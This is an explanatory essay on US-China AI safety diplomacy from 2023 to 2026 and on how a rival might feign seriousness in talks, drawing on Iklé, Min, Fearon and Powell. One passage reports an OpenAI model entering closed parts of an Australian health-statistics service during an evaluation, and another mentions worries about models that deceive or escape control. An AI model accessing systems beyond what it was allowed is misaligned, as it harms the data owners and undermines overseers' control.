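# Can a rival exploit AI safety cooperation, and how can feigned seriousness be guarded against?

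## Rival governments talking about AI safety

American and Chinese companies build the world's most capable AI systems, and since 2023 the two governments have occasionally discussed the dangers of those systems. These discussions are a form of safety cooperation, which here means any talks, exchanges or agreements by which states try to reduce the dangers of a technology. This section mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The two governments are also competing for the lead in frontier AI, and people on each side suspect the other of using safety as a cover for that competition.

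Seth Center led the State Department's delegation to the first round of talks, in Geneva in May 2024. In an NPR interview from the week of the September 2026 Washington summit, published by WVIA as *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*, he said that the Americans had taken their mandate seriously while the Chinese had sought "geopolitical advantage". This is one participant's judgement, given two years later. The White House's statement after the meeting called the discussion "candid and constructive" and did not complain about Chinese motives, but governments describe many meetings that way, so this is only weak evidence against his account. Center also thinks that since 2024 more Chinese researchers have come to take the risks seriously, China's leaders have begun to speak about them a little more openly, and several capable Chinese models have made the country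 more confident.

Chinese officials are suspicious of American security policy. On 13 November 2026, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told American visitors in Beijing that the two countries should cooperate more on AI and oppose the overuse of security and politics as grounds for policy, according to *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026), a report by Vietnam's state broadcaster, VOV. He named no measure, but Chinese officials have long used this language to accuse Washington of invoking danger to justify technology restrictions meant to hold China back. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the complaint extends easily from security to safety.

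### What such cooperation can consist of

Diplomats call official dialogue between governments Track 1, and unofficial dialogue between experts who cannot commit their governments Track 2. The Geneva talks were Track 1. The gathering that Wang Yi addressed was closer to Track 2. It brought American party representatives, strategists and business people together with Chinese officials and academics.

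Exchanging views is the least demanding way for two governments to cooperate on AI safety. Each delegation describes how it sees the risks and what its government asks of its AI companies, without committing to anything. The talks take some officials' time, and a delegate who speaks too freely may give away information.

Incident warnings require more of a government, which has to tell a rival quickly that something has gone wrong in one of its own laboratories, perhaps before anyone understands the event. An incident at OpenAI, the American AI company, is the kind that might call for such a warning. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the company disclosed that one of its models had entered closed parts of an Australian health-statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. OpenAI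 found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. If the servers had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether they were looking at a laboratory accident or an American intelligence operation. A prompt call from Washington might have helped them, though it would have been embarrassing to make.

Sharing testing practices means explaining to the other side how one checks a model for dangerous abilities before release. This helps both sides if both test badly, but a good test also reveals what its designers worry about and perhaps how advanced their own models are. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details, and warns that distrust could obstruct even those. Joint research goes further, with scientists from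 both countries working on the same problem for months or years and sharing methods and data. What they learned about making a model safe might also help them make it more capable.

Binding limits are the most demanding form of cooperation, because each party gives up something it could otherwise build or do and needs some assurance that the other has done the same. The model is arms control, in which states agree to limit the weapons they hold or how they use them, often with verification, meaning ways to check whether the other party is following the rules. Center thinks a "mega treaty" to slow AI down is unlikely, and asks instead whether the two governments could cooperate on a small set of narrow national-security risks where their interests coincide.

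A government's public promise about its own conduct, such as keeping humans in charge of certain weapons, is harder to place on this scale. The promise is a limit in substance, but without definitions or checks it demands little more of the government than an exchange of views does.

### The channel from Woodside to Shenzhen

The official channel began in November 2023, when President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and agreed that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans came from the White House and the State and Commerce departments. China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its planning commission, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign-affairs office. According to the White House, the two sides compared their approaches to AI safety,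 and the Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC".

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two presidents' first understanding on human control of a military decision. It covered one very rare decision. Neither government had publicly proposed handing that decision to a machine, so neither had to change a declared plan to agree.

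Donald Trump, Biden's successor, met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. They agreed to create a Board of Trade (Anews, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026) and unveiled a framework that China calls a "constructive relationship of strategic stability".

The governments took up AI again that September as part of their trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade-consultation mechanism during its eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The chairs were Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The subject had thus moved from a delegation led by the White House and the State Department to tariff negotiators. This gives it more senior attention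 than it had in Geneva, but negotiating safety alongside everything else the two countries want from each other also makes it easier for either side to trade one against the other.

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month and agreed on a standing AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The analysts it cites saw no major breakthrough but thought the working groups were valuable because they might keep disputes from escalating.

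The third summit of the year took place in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, alongside a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding on AI in military decisions. He counted it among the major achievements of Trump's trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

### Whose words are they?

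Much of what newspapers report as agreed between the two governments comes from only one of them. The table compares the two governments' accounts. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue (September) | The White House, in Berkowitz: an "SI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, next meeting by November | Xinhua: an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, next round in November |
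| The incident channel (September) | Bessent, in Sputnik: a direct channel for prompt warnings of serious incidents | Xinhua: a communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Work expected in the dialogue | Bessent, in Sputnik: exchanges on testing models before release and on keeping human judgement in command | The public summary lists neither, according to EconoTimes |
| AI in general (Shenzhen) | Trump, in KJZZ: "joint guardrails" | The official summary, in The Straits Times: greater cooperation on AI |
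| Human control (Shenzhen) | Bessent, in Rediff: humans in every military decision that AI makes, no autonomy for major military actions | Xi, as Xinhua reported and Rediff relays: the two countries should ensure that AI remains under human control |

The two governments give nearly the same account of the September agreement, differing mainly over the name (compare Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, with Xinhua, 2026, *Urgent*). Neither has publicly settled how the incident channel would work. Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would justify using it or what a notification would contain, and EconoTimes adds that nobody has said who would staff it or what should follow an alert. Christopher LaRoche, whose article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* EconoTimes summarises, fears that without shared criteria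 one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

The programme of work comes from Bessent, who set it out in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state-media report. He described what the American side expects, which does not commit China. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry said on 28 September that it was ready to keep talking to the United States through the AI dialogue, while insisting on a central role for the United Nations in governing the technology. Trump opposes such a role for the UN, and in Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

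Trump had argued that regulation would help China win, but a day after meeting Xi he announced joint AI guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

The military understanding is the least documented item in the table. VOA reports that it appears in no written statement released after the talks. Rediff (2026) sets Bessent's version beside Xinhua's, and the two are compatible but not the same. Xi's sentence is about AI as a whole and would fit many different policies. Bessent's has two parts that do not quite match, since the first requires humans to be involved in every military decision that AI makes, while the second rules out autonomy only for "major" actions. A drone that picks its own target in a minor skirmish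 would violate the first part but perhaps not the second. It is also unclear whether "involved" means that a person must approve each strike or may simply switch the system on.

Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the missing definitions matter because China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their adversaries. Under wartime pressure, he said, commanders could come to rely on AI recommendations unless someone has specified in advance which decisions humans must make. American commanders would presumably face the same pressure. The Shenzhen understanding covers much more of what armies do every day than the 2024 nuclear statement did, but there is much weaker evidence that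 both parties agreed to the same thing.

### The chip rule of the same week

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its export controls on AI chips. Export controls are laws that limit which goods and technologies a country's companies may sell abroad, and to whom. In AI, they apply mainly to compute, the processing power needed to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, though it allowed some under licence. But a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in a data centre in a third country.

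The new rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting remote access to chips, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give more than a set amount of computing power to a company with headquarters in China or another restricted country. The threshold equals the maximum output of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between sites. The rule also covers firms that train models on behalf of a Chinese company, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced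 AI Chips* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences as well, with an exemption for American companies that report on their use. Chips already installed abroad can require a new authorisation if the data centre changes its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that the rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Domestic politics can explain the timing without any intent to target the summit. The National Law Review calls the rule "long-awaited", and it came days after the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, resigned in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. The coincidence is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that American talk of danger serves competition, though it must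 have looked like confirmation to anyone in Beijing who already believed this.

The rule's authorship is harder to dismiss. BIS states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, and Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the American side of the AI dialogue. A Chinese negotiator who discusses incident warnings with him is talking to someone whose department has just cut off a source of Chinese compute. A government can sincerely want fewer accidents and also want to stay ahead, so this doesn't prove bad faith. But the Chinese side has no obvious way to tell the two motives apart based on who represents the United States.

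China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Zhu Feng, an international-relations scholar at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but said it would not change America's basic choice to compete with China.

### The November round and the Miami summit

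Both governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue in November. 聯合新聞網 reported that they had confirmed it for the 27th and were preparing for it through their trade-talks channels, partly online and partly in person. The article came out before that date, so it doesn't establish whether the delegations met.

Trump and Xi are next expected to meet at the summit of the G20, the group of major economies, in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come and that the two would meet there, according to the Russian news site aif.ru (*Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that Washington had thinned out the summit's agenda and was treating it as a setting for the two leaders to meet.

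Trade will probably take up much of Trump and Xi's time in Miami, and any talks on the joint guardrails will take place with the chip dispute unresolved. The truce between the two countries comes up for extension on 10 January, less than four weeks after they meet. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Xi's team needs to negotiate "night and day" before Miami to stop further export controls. A new Congress also sits in January, and Democrats have signalled that they will press for stricter controls on chips.

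## What it means to feign seriousness

Feigning seriousness here means taking part in safety talks and presenting an agreement as the aim, while not wanting that agreement or not intending to keep it. This is narrower than "unserious," which a diplomat may use to mean that the other side will not compromise, does not care about the subject, came only to learn something, or will break whatever it signs.

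The strategist Fred Iklé supplied much of the vocabulary for describing feigned seriousness in *How Nations Negotiate* (1964). He used "side effects" for whatever a party gains from talks without any agreement, such as delay, intelligence or propaganda. He also thought governments often negotiate because refusing would look bad. He compared a government that negotiates for public approval to a Pharisee at prayer, who cares about the proper gestures and not the thoughts behind them.

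Eric Min's *Words of War* (2025) quotes that passage and builds a theory of wartime diplomacy on Iklé's idea. Most definitions of negotiation assume that the parties want to agree. Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes*, which Min cites, defines negotiation as communication "designed to reach an agreement". Min's definition requires only that official representatives exchange explicit proposals with the "ostensible" aim of agreeing. He calls talks sincere when a party wants to reach and fulfil an agreement, and insincere when a party uses them mainly for side effects.

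Min's distinction is about intentions, so the failure of talks is little evidence that either side was insincere. Only about a quarter of the wartime negotiations he counted ended the fighting, and some of the rest were honest attempts. An insincere negotiator also doesn't have to fool the opponent. Both sides can know that the talks are a way of passing time but disagree about which of them the time will help.

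### How talking can improve a fallback position

A party judges an offer against its fallback, which is what it can expect if the talks fail. Min calls this the reversion outcome and gives the example of an artist who wants at least $500 for a painting but expects to find a buyer at $1,000, so the artist turns down an offer of $750. If no other buyer appears, the fallback drops to nothing, and the artist will take $500 or perhaps less.

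Min argues that wartime talks can themselves change a party's fallback position, whereas haggling with one client does not change what other clients will pay. A losing army can regroup during a lull, and a government under pressure to make peace can appear to have tried. When the talks collapse, either one is better placed than it was before they began.

The same thing could happen in safety talks. Suppose that a government is behind in some technology and values its prospects without talks at 40 points. Its rival offers an agreement worth 55. Talking costs 5, in officials' time and in the appearance of weakness. Suppose also that the rival holds back a new trade restriction for as long as the talks continue, and that this delay is worth 20 to the government if it never signs. (All the numbers are invented, and the delay adds nothing if it does sign.)

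| What the government does | No side effects | Side effects worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays away | 40 | 40 |
| Talks and signs | 55 − 5 = 50 | 55 − 5 = 50 |
| Talks and lets the talks fail | 40 − 5 = 35 | 40 + 20 − 5 = 55 |

Side effects change the government's best choice from signing to talking without ever signing, even though the agreement is just as good as before and still better than having no talks.

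More generally, let *d* be the value of the agreement to a government, *f* the value of its original fallback position, *s* the value of the talks' side effects and *c* the value it loses by talking. Letting the talks fail is better than signing when *s* > *d* − *f*, and better than staying away when *s* > *c*. Both conditions hold here, since *s* is 20, *d* − *f* is 15 and *c* is 5. A government doesn't need to be unusually dishonest to feign seriousness if the agreement would add little to its fallback position and the talks add a lot.

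The preference can also reverse. After the delay, the government's fallback position is worth 60, so it would still sign if the rival raised its offer to 65. Min likewise says that parties who mainly want side effects may settle if the offer is good enough.

Side effects can also be negative. If the rival takes a request for talks as a sign of weakness and presses harder, *s* falls below zero, and only a party that wants the agreement has reason to ask. Min thinks that outside pressure to negotiate removes much of this deterrent, because a government can say that it came at others' request. This brings more parties into talks, both sincere and insincere.

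Min's evidence comes from wars, where both sides gradually learn from battles what would happen if they kept fighting. He expects more insincere talks when they have learned little, since each side can then believe that time favours it. AI companies publish test results constantly, but people still disagree about which side would gain from another year. In May 2026, *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, published in the newsletter Geopolitechs, collected estimates of China's lag that ranged from almost nothing on some tests to twelve months. If Min's reasoning carries over to peacetime, both governments could be tempted to talk without wanting an agreement.

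### What people mistake for it

A party that wants an agreement may still bargain hard. One much-discussed trade is "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease its export controls on advanced chips and China would promise stronger safety measures. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Washington rejected this trade in 2024 and should do so again. A Chinese negotiator who holds out for the trade but would keep the promises is bargaining, not feigning seriousness. One who planned to take the chips and drop the promises would be feigning, but would say the same things in the negotiations.

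People within a government also want different things. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that he thinks Xi Jinping and Wang Yi sincerely believed the two countries needed to cooperate on AI, though he found them much less urgent about it than the Americans. The officials Beijing then sent to Geneva may have had other priorities. In Washington, a president who wants an agreement may face a Congress that doesn't, and Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese observers expect American politicians to undo whatever the executive branch accepts. In such cases, it is more useful to ask whether the people who can sign and enforce an agreement want it than whether "China" or "America" is sincere.

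The two sides sometimes use the same words to mean different things. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, points out in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Xi called in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable". The phrase can mean protecting users or protecting a country's own technology from foreign threats. Geopolitechs, whose author has taken part in unofficial US-China dialogues, describes a similar gap. Chinese participants there mostly talk about content rules, model registration, copyright and American chip restrictions, while Americans worry about models that deceive people or escape their control. A Chinese official who brings up chips at a meeting on AI safety may therefore think he is on topic. An agreement based on such a misunderstanding could fail as badly as one signed in bad faith, even though neither side had feigned seriousness.

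Sincerity can fade and later return. Min's example is the war between Poland and Soviet Russia. In July 1919 delegates from both sides failed to agree but arranged to meet again in secret, which Min takes as evidence that they wanted a compromise. When the two sides met in Minsk thirteen months later, the battle for Warsaw had just begun. Each made demands it expected the other to reject, because it wanted to see who would win. They signed a peace protocol that October.

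American interest in an AI dialogue has also fluctuated. Sullivan says he urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue it, but they did not seem particularly interested. Their view changed in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with an alarming ability to find and exploit flaws in software. The change of president explains the gap well enough, though someone in Beijing could conclude that Washington had never meant what it said in 2023.

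Finally, both sides may want talks that achieve nothing. Kimmel thinks the American and Chinese governments may each have reasons to talk without acting. A dialogue gives them something to announce after a difficult summit, makes them look responsible and can delay binding rules. They are feigning seriousness if they claim to be seeking an agreement, but not if they say openly that they are only exchanging views. Israel and the Arab states claimed to be seeking an agreement at the Madrid peace conference of 1991. By Min's account, they came because they had to show the United States an interest in peace, and the lack of progress suited them. Both sides feigned seriousness to satisfy the United States, and neither was exploiting the other's hope for a settlement.

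### Exploitation and unequal benefit

Exploitation means using cooperation to improve one's competitive position at the other side's expense, in a way that goes against the cooperation's declared purpose. An agreement can favour one side without being exploitative. If a shared testing rule benefits one country three times as much as the other, and both understood that when they signed, the country that benefits less may have made a poor bargain, but it has not been exploited.

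People tend to confuse unequal benefit with exploitation when they look back on agreements they regret. The Los Angeles Times mentions China's entry into the World Trade Organization as a deal that Washington came to see as bad for American companies. That is evidence of unequal benefit. To show exploitation, one would need evidence that China used the agreement against its declared purpose, for instance by breaking rules it had accepted.

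A government can want insight and influence from AI safety talks and also want fewer accidents. Before the 2024 talks, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said that Beijing joined international discussions of AI partly to gain insight and influence (South China Morning Post, 2024). *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials also value AI safety talks for what Washington can learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government with such motives is feigning seriousness only if it presents an agreement as its aim and would not sign or keep one.

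### Seven hours in Geneva

American sceptics often cite the US-China meeting of 14 May 2024 as evidence that China does not take AI safety seriously. The meeting lasted seven hours at a Geneva hotel, with roughly nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times. Seth Center and Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, led the Americans. Yang Tao led the Chinese. He headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to the ministry's account, translated by Geopolitechs.

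The Americans wanted to talk about the dangers of the most advanced models. According to The Washington Post, a senior official told reporters beforehand that they were focused on how both sides "define risk and safety". Singer writes that the Americans brought technical experts for a detailed conversation about extreme risks. Their complaint about China's misuse of AI was unlikely to reassure the Chinese delegation.

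Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to American export controls. Center has since said that the delegates were professional and courteous but kept to their "standard diplomatic playbook".

Part of the American complaint was about whom China sent. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the drift into politics and trade on a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. The contrast may be overdrawn, since China's technical ministries also sent people and the two Americans in charge held policy posts. But a technical ministry can send a generalist, and neither government's statement names anyone below the delegation leaders.

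This is poor evidence of feigned seriousness. Neither government had presented an agreement as the aim. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), issued the day before, promised only an exchange of views. American officials had also told the media that they expected no concrete agreement, according to the Chinese state-media report *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (Global Times). A delegation that calls a danger academic isn't pretending to worry about it, and the behaviour the Americans describe is closer to open lack of interest. A delegation feigning seriousness would more plausibly have agreed that the danger was grave, proposed a working group and kept it meeting for years.

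Any pretence more likely came earlier, when Xi agreed at Woodside to hold the talks. Zhao thought Beijing also wanted to look like a responsible power. If image and information were its only reasons, agreeing to a dialogue about risk was itself misleading, even though Beijing had not promised to seek an agreement. Sullivan's impression of Xi counts against this, but Sullivan helped set up the channel and has some interest in believing it was worthwhile. Sullivan may also be right about Xi while Center is right about the delegation.

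### Other explanations for the Chinese delegation's behaviour

China's Foreign Ministry called the exchange deep, professional and constructive. It wrote that both sides had recognised that AI poses risks and presented their views on them, and that China wanted the United Nations to lead in governing AI. It also acknowledged taking a "stern stance" on American restrictions, so the two governments agree that the subject came up but differ on whether it crowded out everything else. Center and his colleague Daniel Remler have both spoken to the press about the talks. No Chinese delegate appears to have done so, so almost everything known about Chinese motives comes from Americans or from people who were not there.

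One explanation is that this was a first meeting and nobody expected much from it. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the officials were mid-level and that both countries had set low expectations. Capelouto (2024), in *US and China's AI talks likely won't result in any deals*, found that neither experts nor officials expected pledges. Low expectations explain the lack of results, but not why a delegation dismissed the topic of the meeting.

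Yang may also have had no authority to say anything new. His department manages relations with the United States, and a diplomat can protest against export controls and plead for the United Nations without consulting an AI laboratory. An official with a narrow brief would look to his counterparts very much like the one Center describes.

The Chinese delegation also had recent reasons to be angry. On the day of the talks, Biden announced steep tariff increases on Chinese goods, including a quadrupling of the duty on electric vehicles to more than 100 per cent, according to The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024). Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that his administration was planning to restrict Chinese access to the most advanced AI models. An expert quoted in Global Times said that Washington was weaponising AI to hold China back. Sullivan thinks Chinese officials naturally see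 "a trap" in any American proposal to limit a capability. The suspicion persisted in 2026, when a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another way to contain the country's technology, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). If the delegates shared this suspicion, they would have seen export controls as the obvious test of whether the Americans meant what they said about safety.

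Or they may have feared exposing a weakness. Remler, who took part in the talks, doubts China was ever as uninterested in very powerful AI as it claimed. He thinks it had simply fallen behind, and says the heads of leading Chinese laboratories have complained of too little compute. Calling the subject academic avoids a frank discussion of how models escape control, which might have revealed how far behind China was. On the other hand, the Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing stresses that it is behind in order to win concessions, which a delegation can't easily do while hiding that weakness in the same meeting.

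Sullivan himself thinks the Chinese honestly found the extreme risks abstract, because they were more interested in using AI across their economy than in building a machine that could match people at everything. Later events fit this fairly well. The research group Concordia AI, cited by The Korea Times, found that China's monthly output of frontier AI safety papers rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, which supports Center's impression of a change among Chinese researchers. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year, so the concern had not reached every company.

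The delegation's written instructions would be the most useful evidence for deciding between these explanations. Orders to encourage American hopes of an agreement while avoiding one would be strong evidence of feigning, whereas orders to protest against export controls and report back would point to anger or a narrow brief. It would also help to know what Beijing privately believed about loss of control in 2024. If its own experts were warning of a serious danger, the delegates concealed what their government thought, though this would not show that they had pretended to want an agreement.

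The Americans' conduct matters as well. If they made a small, specific proposal, such as naming an official to call after an accident, and the Chinese refused it without suggesting an alternative, Center's judgement is more convincing. If they made no such proposal, the Chinese had little to be serious about. Two years after Geneva, the two countries had held no other official AI dialogue, and it is unclear who let the channel lapse. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024 suggests that Beijing was not refusing everything, although MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. That same month the United States launched an international network of AI safety institutes and left China out. If Beijing had asked for a second round of talks by then, the American complaint about Geneva would be much weaker.

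## Using talks to gain time

In the invented example above, a government gained 20 points from talks it let fail, because its rival held back a trade restriction while they lasted. A government gains from delay in this way only if its position improves over time relative to its rival's and the rival refrains from something it would otherwise have done.

During the Falklands War of 1982, Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, worried that Argentina would use talks to gain time. *Words of War* quotes her telling a BBC interviewer that Argentina would drag out negotiations while it became harder for Britain to use force. After a month of pressure from several mediators, both governments negotiated anyway, without holding back. British reinforcements still arrived and retook the islands, so the talks did not cause the delay she had feared.

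In October 2022, Ukraine's government refused Russia's call for talks and a ceasefire because it expected Russia to use the time to conscript soldiers and replenish its supplies. Min writes that Russian sources later confirmed that Russia had intended this.

### Why a rising power prefers to wait

The standard account of how time affects bargaining comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war destroys some of what they are fighting over and a peaceful division could leave both better off. One of his answers is that states cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain once the balance of power has changed. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the change has to be to cause war.

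Suppose two states share a territory that yields 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of that yield. One state is declining relative to the other. It has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 a year to it. If it waits a year, its rival's chance of winning will rise from 40 to 70 per cent. The rival will then accept no less than 0.7 × 80 = 56 a year, which leaves the declining state with at most 44. If the declining state cares enough about later years, it does better by fighting now. But if the rival's chance will rise only to 60 per cent, the declining state can keep 52 a year by waiting, so it prefers peace.

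Under Powell's rule for this case, war breaks out when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise in the rival's chance of winning and *d* is the share that fighting destroys. If *d* is 0.2, war breaks out when the rise is more than 25 percentage points. In his general version, bargaining breaks down when the rising side's power grows within one period by more than the two sides together would save by not fighting.

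In this example, the rising state may sincerely promise to go on accepting its present share, but both states know it will have a reason to ask for more when it is stronger. A promise can therefore be worthless even when nobody lies, feigns seriousness or misunderstands the situation. This also makes stalling harder than it looks, because a declining state that understood its position would act at once or demand something for waiting. Stalling works best against a rival that misjudges the trend, thinks time favors it, or has no good way to use its present advantage.

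Sometimes the thing being negotiated is itself a source of power, so each concession weakens a state's hand in the next round. Powell mentions Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. In a later model that Powell discusses, Fearon found that states still avoid war if each concession shifts power only slightly. The danger is a concession that shifts power suddenly, such as control of a mountain pass. Advanced chips are somewhat similar, because a country that buys them can bargain from a stronger position later. A small annual quota of chips would be more like ceding a small strip of territory, while handing over a leading AI model might be more like giving up the pass.

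The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI, claiming that commitment problems, and to a lesser degree secrecy about capabilities, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligent AI. But a state that expects its lead to shrink also has much milder options, such as restricting exports while its rival still depends on them. The American chip rule of November 2026 would fit this reasoning, although domestic politics can also explain it.

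It is unclear whether delay would favour the United States or China. It would help the United States if export controls leave Chinese companies increasingly short of compute, but China if those companies find other chips or learn to manage with fewer. Kimmel observes that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and he considers this a closer parallel to AI than the arms-control treaties people usually cite. A government following the same policy on AI might attend every meeting but put off any binding agreement until it had caught up. Kimmel says some American policymakers already suspect China of this. An American government that thought its lead was growing would have the same incentive to delay.

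### Failed talks in ninety-two wars

In *Words of War*, Min looks for both conditions in 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. To see whether the parties hold back during talks, he compares the number of battles under way on days with and without negotiations. Days with negotiations had about 30 per cent fewer battles. The difference was 43 per cent when the warring parties had arranged the talks themselves and 6 per cent when outsiders had brought them together, and the latter was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

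Fighting might die down for other reasons, which might then make it easier for governments to talk. Min therefore controlled for formal ceasefires, how one-sided recent battles had been, and whether fighting had already been declining over the previous sixty days. He also reused many of the controls from an earlier chapter, whose list includes the stakes of the war, the two sides' material strength and the number of states involved. Ceasefires explain less than one might expect, since only about 9 per cent of negotiations came with one.

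Min compared the fighting in the sixty days before and after each of the 143 periods of negotiation that did not end a war. Fighting was more lopsided after the talks, with his index of the imbalance rising by 0.225, or roughly three-tenths of a standard deviation if one takes the square root of the typical variance he reports. On average, the shift favoured the state that had been attacked. The attacker had chosen when and where to begin, and Min thinks the lull gave its victim time to mobilise. Battle results also moved closer to what the two sides' material resources would predict.

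This second comparison has fewer controls because it compares periods within the same war. Min accounted for other negotiations in the sixty-day windows and for a steady trend over time. He also repeated the analysis with randomly chosen periods instead of the real talks and found no meaningful effect, so the passage of time alone doesn't seem to produce the shift.

The random periods are a useful check, but governments don't start talks at random. If they tend to start them after a run of defeats, some would have recovered without negotiating, and random dates would not capture this. The effect is also strongest after the first failed talks of a war. Min expects this because the victim of an attack has the most catching up to do early on. But an attacker's advantage might fade early even without talks, and not at the steady rate he assumes in his time trend.

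These numbers also don't measure intentions. An army can use a lull that its diplomats never intended to create, so talks can leave a government worse off even when everyone in them is sincere. This makes Min's result more worrying for a government deciding whether to talk, but less useful as evidence that others negotiate in bad faith.

Only part of this carries over to AI. Armies tend to fight less while their governments negotiate, but AI companies have no comparable reason to train fewer models during talks, so someone would have to arrange that restraint separately. A country that has just been attacked may also have reservists and factories it has not yet used. An AI company already using all the chips it can get has no such reserve, although its government might find it more chips.

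Min's conclusion extends the theory to peacetime. He argues that North Korea's talks since the turn of the century have typically produced no new limits on its nuclear programme and have helped it become a nuclear state in practice. He also suggests that Iran's supreme leader may have delayed talks in the summer of 2021 until a new hard-line president took office. But these are individual cases, and Min has no peacetime data comparable to his count of battles.

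### Iran and the plant at Isfahan

Iran's nuclear talks with Britain, France and Germany between 2003 and 2005 resemble the AI case more closely, because the parties were not at war and engineers could keep working while diplomats met. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, had given Iran 50 days to suspend uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for reactors or material for bombs. Iran expected the agency's board to refer it to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions, if it did not comply.

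An Iranian defender of the talks with Europe said that they "gained another year", according to MEMRI, an organisation that translates Middle Eastern media. In that year, Iran completed a plant at Isfahan that converts uranium into the gas used for enrichment.

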